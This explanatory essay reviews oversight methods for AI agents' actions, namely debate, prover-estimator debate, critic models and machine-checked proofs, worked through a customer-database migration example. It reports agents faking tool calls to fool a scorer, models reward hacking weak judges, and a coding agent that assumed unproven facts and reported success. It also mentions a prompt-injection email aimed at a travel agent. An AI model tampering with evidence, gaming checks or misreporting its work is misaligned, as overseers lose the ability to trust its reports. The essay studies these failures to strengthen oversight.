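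Agents have also tampered with evidence outside such scripts. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to alter them. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve an action could be fooled the same way if the agent can edit the transcript the reviewer relies on.

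None of these studies shows a person approving a harmful action because an agent knowingly hid its consequences. A direct test could use the customer database from earlier. Every agent would learn that its filter matches 40,000 records and would have to ask for approval before deleting them. Half would be told that the reviewer refuses any deletion of more than 1,000 records, and the other half that the reviewer approves deletions of any size. If agents in the first group left the number out of their proposals more often, the prospect of a refusal would be the likely reason.

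## Splitting a proposal into claims that can be disputed or proved

Training can reward a second model for finding the bad news that an agent has learned to leave out. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model defends a claim and another attacks it in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The two models narrow their disagreement to one step, and the judge settles only that step. The judge can therefore leave most of the argument unread, whereas the verifier in a prover-verifier game scores a whole solution.

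### Following one disputed claim

Suppose an agent has rehearsed a database migration, a move to a new database system, on a copy of the company's 41,200 customer records. It asks to repeat the move on the live system and claims that the migration loses no data. Nobody can compare every value by eye, so the agent splits the claim:

```
The migration loses no data.
  1      Every customer is in the new database.
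  2      Every field has kept its value.
  2.1      Names and addresses are identical.
  2.2      Login dates are the same dates in a new format.
  2.2.1      The conversion reads every date format in use.
  3      Every order still belongs to the right customer.
```

The second model accepts claims 1 and 3 and disputes claim 2, then 2.2, then 2.2.1. It cites a customer whose last login is 3 March 2026 in the old database and blank in the new one. The reviewer opens both records and sees that the objection is correct. This one comparison disproves the whole claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to read the conversion code.

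This can save a lot of work. If every claim splits into ten, three levels of splitting produce 1,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from code review, in which an argument about a large pull request narrows to which version of a library the live system uses.

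The split can mislead reviewers even when every claim is true. If the customers' signed contracts are in a folder outside the database, all the claims above can be true while the migration leaves the contracts behind. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters in which the dishonest side could make only correct claims that together gave a false impression. The remedy was to let the opponent also dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. In the migration, the second model could then object that the list doesn't cover the contracts, if it knows about the folder.

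### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but no clue to where it was.

To build such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for that claim, then repeat the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false step, but neither the debater nor the opponent knows which one.

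In a simplified example, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a very large number, has no factors. The debater splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. A quick test can show that RSA-2048 has factors, but finding them is far harder. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the two claims is false but can't tell which.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has *N* steps and one is wrong, a reviewer who checks *k* of them finds the flaw with probability

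*k* / *N*

If one of 100 steps is wrong, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require checking 95 steps, which is little less work than checking them all. If 20 of the 100 steps were wrong, five checks would find at least one of them 68% of the time. Random checks are therefore useful for an argument whose conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

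The reviewer also can't reject every proposal that the opponent says has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound one. In the migration, a model trained on thousands of similar scripts might predict with justified confidence that this one loses data, but be unable to name the field or explain the prediction. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may work only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believe many important decisions have no such argument.

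### Estimates in place of objections

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied with prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and also how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
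4. The process repeats with that subclaim. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether it is true.

In each round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities differ from its previous estimate in the direction the prover predicted.

Suppose again that one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and still give almost no chance that all 100 are true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, but the estimate was only one percentage point too low, so the prover earns very little. Under the old rules, the opponent had to pick the false subclaim and would have lost 99 times out of 100.

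The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can always win if it has the correct answers to its subclaims and can find a stable way to split the claim (explained below). Second, against any dishonest prover, some estimator can win on average with comparable computing power. If training reaches the game's equilibrium, the prover should therefore answer almost every question correctly. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the theorem.

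"Comparable" needs qualifying, because the estimator's work grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 1,536 for three subclaims but more than ten billion for ten, so a prover with 100 subclaims has to arrange them in several levels.

### When every claim has to hold

Stability means that small changes in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*. The split is *ρ*-stable if

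*P*(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so *ρ* is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

The migration is much less stable, because it loses data if even one subclaim is false. If exactly one of *q* subclaims is false, chosen at random, each has a 1/*q* chance of being false but the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* equals *q*. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as *ρ* to the power of the number of levels. With four subclaims at each of five levels, that is about 4⁵, or 1,024. There are also 1,024 claims at the bottom level, so the method is no more efficient than picking claims at random. If a single false subclaim could not change the conclusion at any step, *ρ* would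 be 2 and the number of debates would be about 32.

In many consequential actions, as in the migration, a single mistake such as a wrong recipient or a forgotten table is enough to cause harm. The prover must also be able to determine whether its subclaims are true, and some depend on events it can't predict, such as a colleague editing the database during the move.

An unstable argument does not let a dishonest prover win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to make their method useful, because without it the method rejects honest proposals along with dishonest ones. The protection against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right answer on a single question that puts a company's only customer database at risk.

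Sometimes the agent can make its claim more stable by changing the action. If the company keeps the old database for a month, the agent only has to show that the migration loses no data permanently. That claim fails only if the migration drops data that the company can't recover from the old copy.

### What happened when people and models judged debates

Two recent experiments found that debate helped people who started with mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life. Each question had two possible answers. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who questioned a single model arguing for one answer (called consultancy) went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

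The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would score 50%. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, small enough that chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between their final scores. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related topic after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Models imitating particular kinds of people scored 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Carro and colleagues had less success with model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

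Earlier experiments with debate also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues' review of them suggests that debate helps most when the debaters can read a text the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Agents that make proposals often have this advantage, because they have read files that the reviewer hasn't.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version closer to reviewing a proposal. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The score below (macro-F1) gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

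| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic wrote instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic,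 a team could measure whether it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge tests its objections.

Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. If that also holds for agents' proposals, a single independent critique would provide most of the benefit of a debate and take less time to read.

Debate can also change what a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy began to fall after peaking at 72.6%. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy mostly stayed there. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%.

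But the critic can learn to mislead the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may cut useful explanation. In a similar study by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to win with spurious objections.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. No reviewer had to approve an action, which would also require the critic to notice consequences not stated in the question.

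### Proofs that a machine checks

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using debate for uncertain claims and machine-checked proofs for mathematical ones, where a single wrong step can invalidate the argument. A proof checker examines every step, so it catches an error even when all the other steps are correct.

The idea of attaching a proof to a request dates from 1996. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, which lets an operating system safely run code from strangers. The system publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The system can check the proof quickly, even if it was hard to find.

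*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) explains why the recipient of a program has to trust only the checker and the policy, not the supplier. The recipient's own software works out from the program and the policy exactly what the supplier must prove. If someone alters the program or the proof, either the check fails or the program is still safe.

One of Necula's examples is a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy specifies which parts of memory the routine may read and requires the result to be a whole number, but not necessarily the correct total, so a routine that always returned 0 would also pass.

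Lean, a widely used proof checker, can handle much richer statements. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach a Lean proof to every tool call. Software called the Airlock determines what the agent must prove and runs the call only if the proof is valid. It also blocks any other way for the agent to reach protected money and documents.

In their main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating yet. The hotel then gets a 5, which is still below the minimum. A malicious email later prompts the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects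 that call too. No valid proof exists for either call, so the Airlock can reject both without detecting the commission or the malicious email.

The family still has to trust the descriptions of what each tool does, the model that rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the contract itself. The contract's formula for a completed trip requires a visa and a hotel booking for each of the three nights, but it would allow a different hotel every night and doesn't include transport. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing an agreement can't fix terms that are wrong.

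### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user wants and what a program does the "intent gap". A formal specification, the precise statement that a proof must establish, can narrow it but can also contain it. The migration agent might offer to prove either of these:

*A*: for every record *r* in *old*, some record *s* in *new* has the same customer number

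*B*: for every record *r* in *old*, some record *s* in *new* satisfies *back*(*s*) = *r*

Here *back* converts a record to the old format. Statement *A* is true even if the conversion erases 39,960 login dates, while *B* is false if it erases even one. But *B* can also mislead, because both statements are true if *old* refers to an empty test copy with no records to check.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper tests models on 182 faulty pairs of requests and specifications in the programming language Dafny, and the programs passed verification in every case.

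Models often write faulty specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had models turn 581 competition problems into specifications, then tested these on correct and incorrect inputs and outputs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and other leading models got between 51.1% and 57.8%. Some models wrote faulty specifications for problems they could solve with correct code. A model judging the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests found.

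People make these mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with specifications written by people. The audit found errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. The agents' own specifications appeared valid for 87.0% to 98.8% of the problems. That is much better than the results in *Verus-SpecGym*, but the problems were different and the agents judged most of their own specifications.

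The agents in that audit could prove programs correct for up to 92.3% of the sound specifications, so proofs were rarely the obstacle. As proofs get easier to produce, reviewers will spend more of their effort judging what each proof establishes.

A specification can also copy a program's mistake. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications from a written requirement and a program that might be wrong. Some faulty programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to exclude the bug, and others because it described what the program did instead of what was required. Having the model work from the requirement first did not fully solve this.

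An agent can pass a check without proving the statement. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that a coding agent couldn't prove some facts, so it told the proof software to assume them and then reported success. A person noticed, and the researchers banned the practice. The agent later excluded parts of the code from the proof instead.

### Helping a reviewer judge the statement

Most reviewers can't read a formal specification, so they need a translation. If the translator has seen the user's request, the translation may describe the request instead of the specification. *claimcheck* therefore has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the request, and another compare the translation with the request.

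Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the formal language, and the two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. About half of the gain came from a list of harmless differences and common errors, which helped the single model too. In a variant where the second model also saw the specification, the strongest model tested gained almost nothing from the translation, though a person who can't read the specification would still need the translation.

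Examples of wrong results are another way to test a specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) gave the verifier results that a correct specification should exclude. If the verifier accepted one, the model had to try again. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four faulty specifications that went through this process.

For the migration, the reviewer could see a summary like this in place of the proof:

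```
Proved:       a fixed program can rebuild every old customer
              and order from the new database
Checked on:   41,200 customers in the production database
Assumes:      nobody edits the old database during the move
Rejects:      a blank login date, a missing order (both tested)
Not covered:  files stored outside the database
```

The proof software can list the assumptions itself, so the agent can't leave one out. The last line is harder to produce automatically, because someone has to know what else the company stores. A reviewer who remembers the folder of signed contracts can object to that line without reading the proof.
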